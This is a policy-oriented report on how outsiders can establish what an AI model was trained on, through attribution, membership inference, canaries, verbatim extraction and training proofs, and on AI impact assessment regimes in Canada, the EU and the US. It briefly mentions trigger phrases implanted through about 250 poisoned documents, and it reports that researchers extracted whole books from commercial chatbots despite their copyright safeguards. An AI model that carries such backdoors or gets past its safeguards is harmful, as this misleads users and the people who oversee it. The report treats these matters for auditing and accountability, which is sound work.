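*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by studying combinations of many outputs at once. The largest language model it tested had only 92 million parameters. For pretraining data, *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) learns small adjustments to the model's internal activity that imitate the effect of training on different parts of the data, instead of tracing the weights. The table compares MAGIC with the results reported in *STRIDE* for a model of 1.38 billion parameters.

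| Method | Data studied | Correlation with actual retraining | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning, 2 billion parameters | 0.97 | 3 to 5 times the training cost, per output |
| STRIDE | Pretraining, 1.38 billion parameters | 0.17 | 10 hours on one chip |
| LoGRA, based on influence functions | Same | 0.11 | About 52 hours |
| GTE, which compares the meaning of texts | Same | 0.13 | 3 hours |

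The tests differ, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the others. A correlation of 0.17 is still low, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the ranking of results. A method with that correlation may help developers choose better data, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute over whether a particular book caused a particular answer. Dagli and colleagues have not yet extended their method to reinforcement learning.

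Part of the inaccuracy may be fixable. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had supplied each one. When one document stated each fact, a well-known method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and a simple word search did better. Standard methods did badly because they average their scores over a whole document, although only a few words may contain the fact. When the researchers counted only the highest-scoring words and corrected a tendency to ignore words the model already predicted confidently, the share of right documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

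Finding the right documents may not be enough to change the behaviour. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary language. Suppressing particular words during training cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

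All these methods start from an output that somebody wants to explain. They could help an investigator trace gibberish to planted documents after a user entered the trigger phrase by chance, but they can't reveal a trigger that nobody has entered yet.

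## Can outsiders work out what a model was trained on without the developer's help?

Most developers publish neither their training data nor a list of the works in it, so the novelist may have nothing to search. She can still test the finished model. A model gets better at predicting the text it is trained on, and researchers look for traces of this. The traces are usually too faint to show that a model learned from one particular text, although some famous books are exceptions.

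### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text or image was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated it on classifiers from commercial services, including Google's and Amazon's. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where just learning that a person is included could reveal something private.

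The tester first feeds the text to the model and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and a low loss means the text was predictable to the model. If the loss is 2, the typical token had a probability of about 14%.

A low loss alone is weak evidence that a model was trained on a text, because some texts, such as nursery rhymes, are easy for any good model to predict. The tester therefore subtracts the loss of a reference model that has not seen the text. If a page of the novel has a loss of 2.0 in the suspect model and 2.6 in the reference model, the suspect model predicts the page better than its general difficulty would suggest. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) also describes corrections that need less computation,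 such as dividing the loss by the text's size after compression with the standard program zlib.

The tester then needs a threshold. One way to set it is to score similar texts that were certainly not in the training data and choose a value that only 1% of them pass, which makes the false positive rate 1%. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that pass the same threshold. It shows how useful the test is when false positives have to be rare.

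Even when a test has a low false positive rate, most of the texts it flags may not have been in the training data. Suppose a test catches 5% of training texts, has a 1% false positive rate, and is run on 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 were in the training data. It flags 50 of those 1,000 and 990 of the other 99,000, so under 5% of the flagged texts were in the training data. If half of the 100,000 had been in the training data, the figure would be about 83%. In both cases, a flag multiplies the odds that a text was in the training data by five, so the final odds depend on how likely the text was to be there before the test.

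### Results on language models

Duan and colleagues tried five such tests on the open Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1, none scored above 0.6 on any type of text except computer code.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a large language model was trained on a particular text. The model is trained on most of its text only about once, among billions of other words, so it retains little of any one document. Text it was not trained on also overlaps with text it was. In the average Wikipedia article that Pythia had not trained on, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in its training data. Duan and colleagues think earlier studies got better results because they compared old training texts with newer unseen ones, which a test can tell apart by when they were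 written.

Stronger tests do somewhat better. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, so that they could compare a model's loss on a text with the losses of many models that had or hadn't trained on it. Under realistic training conditions, the test's score never reached 0.7, and it was only 0.55 for the largest model. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 barely improved the score. The test worked better when training text was repeated. One small model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when it was trained twice on half as much text.

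In one of these experiments, half of all the candidate texts were training texts, as were 713 of the 1,000 that the test rated most suspicious. If only one in 100 candidates had been a training text, about 2% of the texts above the same cutoff would have been training texts. The test's verdict on many individual texts was also close to arbitrary, and could change if the researchers reordered the training data.

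An outsider could not run a test this strong on a commercial model, because the reference models must be trained on similar data. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes such models as costly and often impractical for language models. The results of Hayes and colleagues are therefore closer to an upper limit on what the novelist could achieve than to a prediction.

The newest evidence, from October 2026, supports the same conclusion. *OLMo-Detect* compares 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers matched training texts and unseen texts in wording and, where possible, in quality and date. To check the match, they had a classifier try to tell the two sets apart from the texts alone, and it did no better than chance. The best tests, including the simple zlib correction, averaged 0.68. Badly matched texts moved scores by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down, so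 a poor comparison set could make a test look much better or worse than it is.

The better tests detected problems from purpose-built mathematics datasets much more easily, averaging 0.86 on them and 0.59 on everything else. On one set of school mathematics problems, they scored between 0.95 and 1.00 for OLMo 3. Membership inference may therefore be more useful for finding leaked test questions than for finding novels.

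### Why a high score is not proof

A court would want to know how often a test wrongly finds that a model was trained on a particular work. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can measure this for a commercial model. A novelist who suspects that a model was trained on her book would need to compare that model with a version trained without the book. She can't make one because she doesn't know the rest of the data or the training method, and she couldn't afford the computing.

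Researchers have tried to address this problem by choosing other texts for comparison, but each choice has a weakness. Books published after the model's training may differ in topic or style, so the model could do worse on them for that reason alone. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but they don't help test a book published ten years earlier. The developer may also have collected some sources long before the official cutoff.

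An author could instead test whether a model finds her published book more likely than her unpublished drafts, but this can give a false positive. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still find "Harry Potter" more likely, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. The test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the novels.

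In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership inference tests often flag texts that merely resemble a training text. They describe how a developer accused based on such a test could discredit the auditor before a judge by showing that the test also flags similar texts the developer never used.

The argument is strongest against treating a membership inference test as conclusive evidence of whether a model was trained on a particular text. Zhang and colleagues accept that such tests can still narrow down a long list of candidate texts if someone then checks each hit by other means.

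### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper with thousands of articles can combine many weak signals that a model was trained on them, a method called dataset inference. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) concludes that membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data, works on large language models only when it uses multiple documents.

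Testing many articles together can reveal an effect of training that is too small to detect in a single article. If training shifts the scores of articles by a tenth of a standard deviation, the test would score about 0.53 on single articles, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 2,000 suspect articles and 2,000 unseen ones, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.03 standard deviations. The shift is more than three times that, and chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 tests.

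However, the calculation also detects any other difference between the two groups. If the newspaper's unpublished articles are slightly rougher than its published ones, comparing 2,000 of each will make that difference look highly significant too. A larger collection reduces random error but doesn't correct a bad comparison, so Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies. The method also can't show which articles the developer used.

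### Planting a random string

The newspaper can avoid the problem of finding a fair comparison if it prepares before the developer collects the data. It draws a nine-digit number at random, records it, and hides it in the code of a web page, where only a crawler is likely to read it. Researchers call such a string a canary. Later, the newspaper draws another 999 numbers in the same way and measures how well the model predicts each of the 1,000.

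If the model never saw the page, the real number is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. In general, if the newspaper accuses the developer only when the real string is among the top k of N candidates, the false positive rate is at most k/N. Zhang and colleagues point out that this holds however the developer trained the model, so the newspaper doesn't need to know about the training.

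A positive result is convincing, although the developer may have found the number on another website that copied the page along with its code. A negative result may mean only that the developer stripped out hidden text or that the model didn't retain a number that appeared once in its training data. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it doesn't work for books already in circulation.

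Watermarking spreads the signal through the text itself. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the writing software slightly favours words from one of them. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the preference. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this preference when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. Because the method requires software to choose the words, it might suit a company that publishes machine-written text, but few novelists would accept it.

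### Long passages reproduced word for word

A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage of a novel exactly by coincidence. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would complete 50 tokens without a mistake only about 0.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues estimate the risk of a false accusation as roughly the number of prompts the tester tried divided by the number of plausible continuations of the text. For 50 tokens of original prose, there are so many plausible continuations that the risk is practically zero.

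Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows why shorter matches are unreliable. In one experiment, an OLMo 2 model was given the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. It correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for ten tokens, but also 1.84% of the newer ones, which count as false positives. Over 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A single match accounted for the 0.04%, and the model had probably seen that text elsewhere.

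Cooper writes that people involved in current or possible lawsuits wanted to cite *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That measure counted matches of only five words, in generated text about 100 times as long as the book. The prompts could also have given away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the study also found genuine matches of hundreds of words. Cooper co-wrote all the book experiments described below and is therefore the main source of the rival evidence, but the figures for short matches support the criticism.

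#### Books in open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate how likely it is to produce a given passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did this with 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They prompted a model with 50 tokens of a book, calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book.

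The table shows how much of two novels lay in passages that a model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing. All three models had trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that included both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 25.48% | 0.27% |
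| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 had also memorised George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely, and the researchers got it to write out a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* novel. But it had memorised little or nothing of most books, and only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. A company can therefore truthfully quote a low average while its model contains whole novels.

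To check for false positives, the researchers ran the same procedure on four books published after Llama 3.1's training. They found only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi-4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and it reproduced only famous passages, such as verses from the King James Bible that one of the books quoted. A long match therefore proves that the words were in the training data, but not where the developer got them. The novelist would get better evidence by testing passages that nobody is likely to have quoted.

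#### Books in commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. Counting only long matching passages, they recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

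The researchers warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. They also chose mainly books that Llama was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments still recovered 10% or less of a book. All four models are now outdated. Even so, the results show that safeguards had not removed the books from the models, and that outsiders could sometimes prove what a closed model had trained on.

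### Why failure to reproduce a text proves nothing

*Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all three models in the table, but none of them could reproduce as much as 0.4% of it. If its author had relied on this test, he might have concluded that nobody had used his book. A model memorises only some of its training data, and it is more likely to memorise text that appears in many places online. An obscure novelist is therefore less likely to find evidence than a famous one.

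A model can also have memorised text that it will practically never write. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer novel by the same author that Llama 3.1 couldn't have seen. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the newer book. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A tester making 1,000 attempts a second could need longer than the age of the universe to get the model to write the least likely memorised passages.

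This comparison relies on a newer book, a method Zhang and colleagues distrust. A difference in style is less likely to explain the result here, though, because 55.6% of the older novel still passed when the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times stricter. The researchers also had to remove quotations from some of the newer books before using them. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, their comparison for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe.

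Safeguards can also hide memorised text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4.0% does not measure how much it had memorised. A successful membership test also does not mean that the model will reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 training texts that their test had correctly flagged. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

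### What lawsuits have revealed

An American court can make a developer hand over evidence that no outside test could produce. When authors sue a developer, their lawyers can use discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must give the other relevant material, to obtain internal messages, download records and sometimes the training data itself.

The June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online libraries, and had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. The evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta* showed that Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries. The public learned this before the EU or California required training data summaries.

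Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, and a searchable list of about 480,000 works was released with the settlement. Authors could look up their books in it, which neither the EU's form nor California's law would let them do. A match shows that Anthropic downloaded a book, but not that it trained a particular model on it, because the company didn't train on every copy it kept.

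Some plaintiffs have had little extraction evidence. In the same two American cases, Ahmed and colleagues report, the courts found that training on copyrighted works can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In Germany, the music rights society GEMA won a ruling against OpenAI that both a model's outputs and the memorised text inside it can be infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was pending when Ahmed and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

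Discovery in a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and courts let companies keep much of the material confidential. Plaintiffs also use it to answer their own questions, and an author outside the case learns only what the judge or the parties make public.

### Proof of training data

A developer that wants people to believe its account of the training data could let a verifier check it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this a proof of training data. The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run, which includes the data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

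The verifier picks a stretch of training between two checkpoints, trains the earlier checkpoint on the data the developer declared for that stretch, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Chips rarely reproduce a calculation exactly, so the verifier allows a mismatch that is small compared with how far the weights moved during the stretch. A large mismatch suggests that the developer used different data or invented the checkpoints.

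Re-running all of the training would take about as much computation as the original, so Choi and colleagues add a less demanding test for the parts that the verifier doesn't re-run. They found that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and that this advantage then fades. At each checkpoint, the verifier takes a sample of the declared texts and checks whether the model has suddenly become better at predicting them, compared with texts it never saw. If many of the declared texts show no improvement, the developer probably skipped them. The main weakness of membership inference is that a text leaves only a faint trace in the finished model, but the trace is much clearer in a checkpoint saved minutes or hours after the model read the text.

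A dishonest developer might still construct a false training history that ends at the right weights. For example, it could train on pirated books first, then present the resulting weights as the random starting point of a legitimate training run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, a 2023 proposal for a public data trust, describes a similar risk that a developer trains on privately scraped data before training on the approved data. To guard against such tricks, Choi and colleagues have the developer commit in advance to a random number that fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data.

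In experiments on GPT-2 and other fairly small language models, these checks caught all the practical forgeries researchers had published. They added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The developer can't produce a full proof for an old model unless it saved the checkpoints and random settings during training.

The checks would almost certainly miss a change to a few documents. A developer that declared everything except one novel would probably pass, and so would one whose data contained the 250 planted documents that Souly and colleagues needed to implant a trigger. The method is better suited to testing large claims, such as a claim that a model was trained only on licensed text or on no more than a certain amount of data. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not proved their checks secure against new forgeries.

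The verifier must see the weights and all the training data, which are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets. Cryptography could in principle solve this problem, but in 2023 Choi and colleagues judged such methods impractically slow for training and left the problem to later work. Researchers have since sped up cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer, but a training run involves far more computation than one answer. Neither the EU's form nor California's law requires developers to keep a transcript that anyone could check this way.

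## How is an impact assessment of an AI system done, and does it change decisions?

Before a government department uses software to decide whose benefit claim an officer opens first, an impact assessment should establish what will happen to the people who claim. Even a complete, verified account of the model's training data wouldn't show this. Most assessment methods follow similar steps, although Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes*, a summary of a report on how organisations do this work, notes that organisations often repeat the steps or take them in a different order.

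### The usual procedure

Suppose a department receives 50,000 benefit claims a year and wants a tool to rank them so that officers deal with the most urgent first. The assessors begin by describing the system and its purpose, and their findings depend heavily on what they count as part of the system. If they describe only the software, it looks harmless because it ranks the claims and officers still decide them. But officers may run short of time, and assessors who consider what then happens to the lowest-ranked claims will see that the tool can leave people without money for weeks.

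Next they work out whom the tool will affect. The result depends on how finely they divide people into groups. An assessor who writes "claimants" has included every claimant, but may overlook that the tool gets less usable information from people who file on paper or in a second language. Claimants' children and landlords also depend on prompt payment, though they may not appear in the department's data.

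The assessors have to choose what to compare the tool with before they can list its harms and benefits. Ranking claims looks worse than an ideal service in which an officer reads every claim on the day it arrives, but better than an eight-week backlog. The benefits are often easier to quantify because the project team needed a target, such as days saved, to get its budget, while nobody has a similar reason to estimate how many people will miss a rent payment.

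The assessors then rate how likely and how severe each harm is. Suppose the tool wrongly sends 2% of claims to the back of the queue. This is unlikely to happen to any one claimant, but the department can expect it to happen to about 1,000 people a year. An assessor could honestly tick "unlikely" or "almost certain", depending on whether the rating is for one claimant or for the whole department. Many risk matrices multiply the two ratings, which can also mislead. On scales from 1 to 5, a constant minor nuisance (5 × 1) scores the same as a rare disaster (1 × 5).

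Assessors can easily treat a planned mitigation as though it already worked. A common mitigation is to have a person check the software's output. If officers have four minutes per claim and see the tool's ranking first, they may seldom disagree with it. Assessors would need to run a trial to find out, and they should keep the original risk rating until they have done so.

Someone then has to decide whether to go ahead. Timing probably matters most, since a department that has already signed a vendor contract will find it hard to do anything except proceed with conditions. It also helps to agree beforehand how much harm would be too much, because after months of work almost any result can look acceptable.

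The department then publishes the assessment. If it does so only after launch, people will raise objections when changes are expensive. If it publishes a score without the reasoning, readers can't tell which answers to dispute. The last step is review, and the department has to decide what will trigger it. A review scheduled for two years away won't help if, after six months, officers start using a low ranking as a reason to refuse claims.

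### Scoring a benefits tool in Canada

Canada's federal government has turned much of this procedure into a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete it and publish the final results before deploying any system that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. Our ranking tool would probably count even though officers decide every claim. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for applying American risk guidance in Canada, adds that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply and that the directive does not cover provincial governments.

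The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide dated May 2026, lists the maximum score for each area. The scores for our benefits tool, in the last column of the table, are invented.

| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Why the department wants to automate; whether it serves disadvantaged groups | 22 | 12 |
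| System | What the system can do, who built it and who is accountable for it | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, and whether it keeps learning | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | What kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, money and the environment; how long they last and whether they are reversible | 52 | 26 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security, accuracy and bias | 55 | 26 |
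| Raw impact score | | 169 | 82 |

Questions about effects on people and the environment carry 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than questions about data. A system that handles a lot of sensitive data can therefore outscore one that does more harm with less data.

The department divides its score by 169 to find the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers results up to 25%, Level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) anything above 75%. With 82 points, our tool is at 48.5%, or Level II.

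The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultations and 67 for measures such as checking data quality, keeping records and protecting privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more) deducts 15% from the raw impact score, and one that earns fewer deducts nothing.

Suppose the team couldn't yet answer two risk questions, whether anyone could explain the rankings and whether the tool would treat people with disabilities differently. The guide tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so unanswered questions make a project look safer. The team later learns that no one can explain the rankings and that the tool would treat people with disabilities differently. The real weights vary by question, but if these two answers add three points each, the raw score rises to 88.

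| Version of the answers | Raw score | Mitigation score | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers unknown | 82 | 60 | 82 (48.5%) | II |
| Both answers turn out to be bad | 88 | 60 | 88 (52.1%) | III |
| The same, with two more mitigation points | 88 | 62 | 74.8 (44.3%) | II |

Two mitigation points reverse the one-level increase caused by two bad answers. The resulting 15% deduction is more than twice the six points those answers added, and it does not depend on what the answers were. The team could get it by improving its privacy paperwork without making the rankings any easier to explain. The deduction can never lower a system by more than one level.

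### What a higher level requires

If a system is at Level II or above, the department must have at least one qualified expert review it, and must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The department must also analyse how the system affects people of different genders and backgrounds. The next table, based on the directive's 2023 text, shows some of the duties that changed when our tool moved between the two levels.

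| | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A person must |
| What the public learns | That the department uses an automated system | The same, plus a published description of the system |
| Staff training | Documentation | Documentation and completed courses |
| Who approves the launch | No special approval | The deputy head, the department's most senior official |

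At Level IV, the Treasury Board has to approve the system. *Progress on AI in government*, the Canadian government's chronology, records that amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, so some of these duties may now be stricter. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes a final decision by a human as mandatory at the top two levels.

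These duties mean that a score can change a system without anyone having to persuade others that it should change. But the most important duty, which is to have a person make the final decision, would barely affect our tool, because officers already do that for every claim. The harm comes from the order in which they reach the claims, which that duty doesn't cover.

Departments must complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of design and again just before launch, and should update it when the system's functions or scope change. Only a new assessment can lower a system's level, even if the department meets the duties of its current level.

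A real assessment of a similar tool came out much lower. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that helps manage the workload of benefit claims gives it 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points on an older version of the questionnaire. This put the software at Level I, so the department didn't need a peer review or a notice to claimants. One safeguard the assessment describes is that officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file, but claimants who don't know that software was involved have less reason to ask.

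### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

A European agency that used AI to judge who is eligible for benefits would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under *Article 27* of the AI Act. The duty falls on the organisation that uses a high-risk system, not on its developer. It covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice (*Recital 96*). It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. AI that manages critical infrastructure is exempt.

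A bank that screens loan applicants therefore has to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants doesn't. The Act still counts the employer's software as high-risk and gives its vendor other duties, but nobody has to write down in advance how the tool will affect this employer's applicants.

An assessment must describe:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
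- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

Article 27 requires no score and sets no threshold, so an organisation that describes a serious risk can still go ahead, although other laws may stop it. The organisation also doesn't have to estimate the benefits, which makes it hard to judge whether a risk is worth taking. The duty applies to the first use of a system, whereas large online platforms must repeat their risk assessments every year under the Digital Services Act. An organisation must update its answers if they go out of date, and in similar cases it can reuse an earlier assessment or one by the provider. Reuse saves work but may defeat the purpose, because a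 provider in another country is unlikely to know which claimants in a particular city have trouble with online forms.

Lawmakers postponed these requirements in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July. Article 27 now applies from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes the system's design might never have to assess it. The amendments also let organisations copy or refer to relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data.

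The organisation must send its results to the national market surveillance authority, using a template that the AI Office has to develop. It doesn't have to publish the full assessment. Public authorities, but not banks or insurers, must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, most of which is public.

### HUDERIA, ISO/IEC 42005 and the American rules

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Assessors first analyse the context to decide whether a system needs a full assessment. If it does, they consult the people it may affect, assess the risks and draw up a mitigation plan. They rate the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed, and they consider probability separately. For our benefits tool, they would rate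 a missed rent payment separately from an eviction, whereas a single score for "economic impact" might combine the two. Consultation is more central to HUDERIA than to the Canadian or EU assessments, but following HUDERIA is voluntary.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from May 2025, is also guidance. It advises organisations on when to do an assessment, who should approve it and what to record, including foreseeable misuse and what happens when the system fails. Organisations set their own scales and their own limits on acceptable harm. Because the standard contains no requirements, an auditor can't certify that a company meets it. If a vendor says it "follows ISO/IEC 42005", the buyer learns which headings the vendor used but little about what it found.

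The American rules have more force. Memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must record the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the results of an independent review. An official must then formally accept the remaining risk. If an agency can't meet the memo's minimum practices, it must stop using the system or obtain a waiver from its own chief AI officer.

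An agency using our ranking tool could argue that the ranking isn't a principal basis for any decision, because officers still read each claim. Employers in New York City can make a similar argument to avoid a bias audit.

| Scheme | Who must do it | What must they publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments, for systems that make or support administrative decisions | The final results, and from Level II a peer review or its summary |
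| EU, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance, from December 2027 | Public authorities: a summary; others: nothing |
| HUDERIA | Nobody | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | Nothing |
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies, for high-impact AI | No duty to publish the assessment; agencies list their AI uses in a public inventory |

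### How many Canadian assessments are public

Canada has the strictest publication rule of the five, but for years it led to few published assessments. In 2024, five years after the directive began, researchers counted 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*.

In November 2025 the government released the first version of a register of its AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found 409 systems from 42 institutions in it. Eighteen is about 4% of 409, but this isn't a compliance rate, because the two counts are more than a year apart and the register includes systems that are still in development or that departments have retired. Many others don't need an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the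 duty to decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, so a tool that translates internal emails wouldn't need one.

Outsiders also can't easily work out the right figure. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa writes that departments should publish their assessments on the government's open data portal, and that some assessments are there. She recommends that the register link to them. Without links, someone who can't find an assessment doesn't know whether the department skipped it, failed to publish it or never needed one.

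Das, Tessono and colleagues found that departments use 86% of the registered systems internally, but an internal tool can still affect the public. Our tool, for example, could count as internal if only officers see its rankings. The register entries also contain little information about how staff use their own judgement when they work with a system, or how uncertain its output is. A claimant who found our tool in the register would still not know whether officers ever open claims out of order.

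### Whether the published assessments are any good

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises the yes-or-no questions in a completed Canadian assessment, such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" Two officials could reasonably answer differently, and the form left them no room to explain. The questions on mitigation asked whether the department had a documented process for unexpected effects, but not what in the design might cause them. The 2025 revision of the questionnaire added more detailed questions and more space for explanations. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that it still consists largely of set questions, often answered yes or no or on a scale.

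Their study compares an official assessment with the experiences of people affected by the system. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications by risk, which affects how officers handle them. The researchers read the department's assessment and the National Research Council's peer review, then analysed discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, procedural safeguards and limited effects. The applicants mostly couldn't tell how the department had reached a decision, so they compared cases and guessed. For many, the wait itself was a serious harm that the assessment didn't adequately capture.

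The study shows that applicants worried about something that the assessment gave little attention to, and the same could easily happen with a tool that ranks benefit claims. How much harm the sorting does remains unclear, because people who post about their visas online are probably more anxious or unhappy than the average applicant, and some of their delays may have had nothing to do with the software.

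The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's problems. Departments choose their own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A later consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system, and that departments record complaints and every case in which a person overrides the software. Records of overrides would be particularly useful. If officers had changed the tool's order only twice in 50,000 claims, for example, the records would show that human review had made little difference to it.

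### Cases in which an assessment made a difference

There is little evidence on whether assessments stop or change AI systems, partly because of how governments publish the assessments. Canadian departments publish them just before launch, so if an assessment stops a system, there is normally no public document. Departments also publish only the second version of the questionnaire, not the one from the design stage, so readers can't see what the department changed in between.

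The best-documented case of a government abandoning a system is Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model built to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The city tested the model for bias, found that it wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, and corrected this. In a live pilot in 2023 the bias reappeared, this time against Dutch nationals and women, and the city ended the project.

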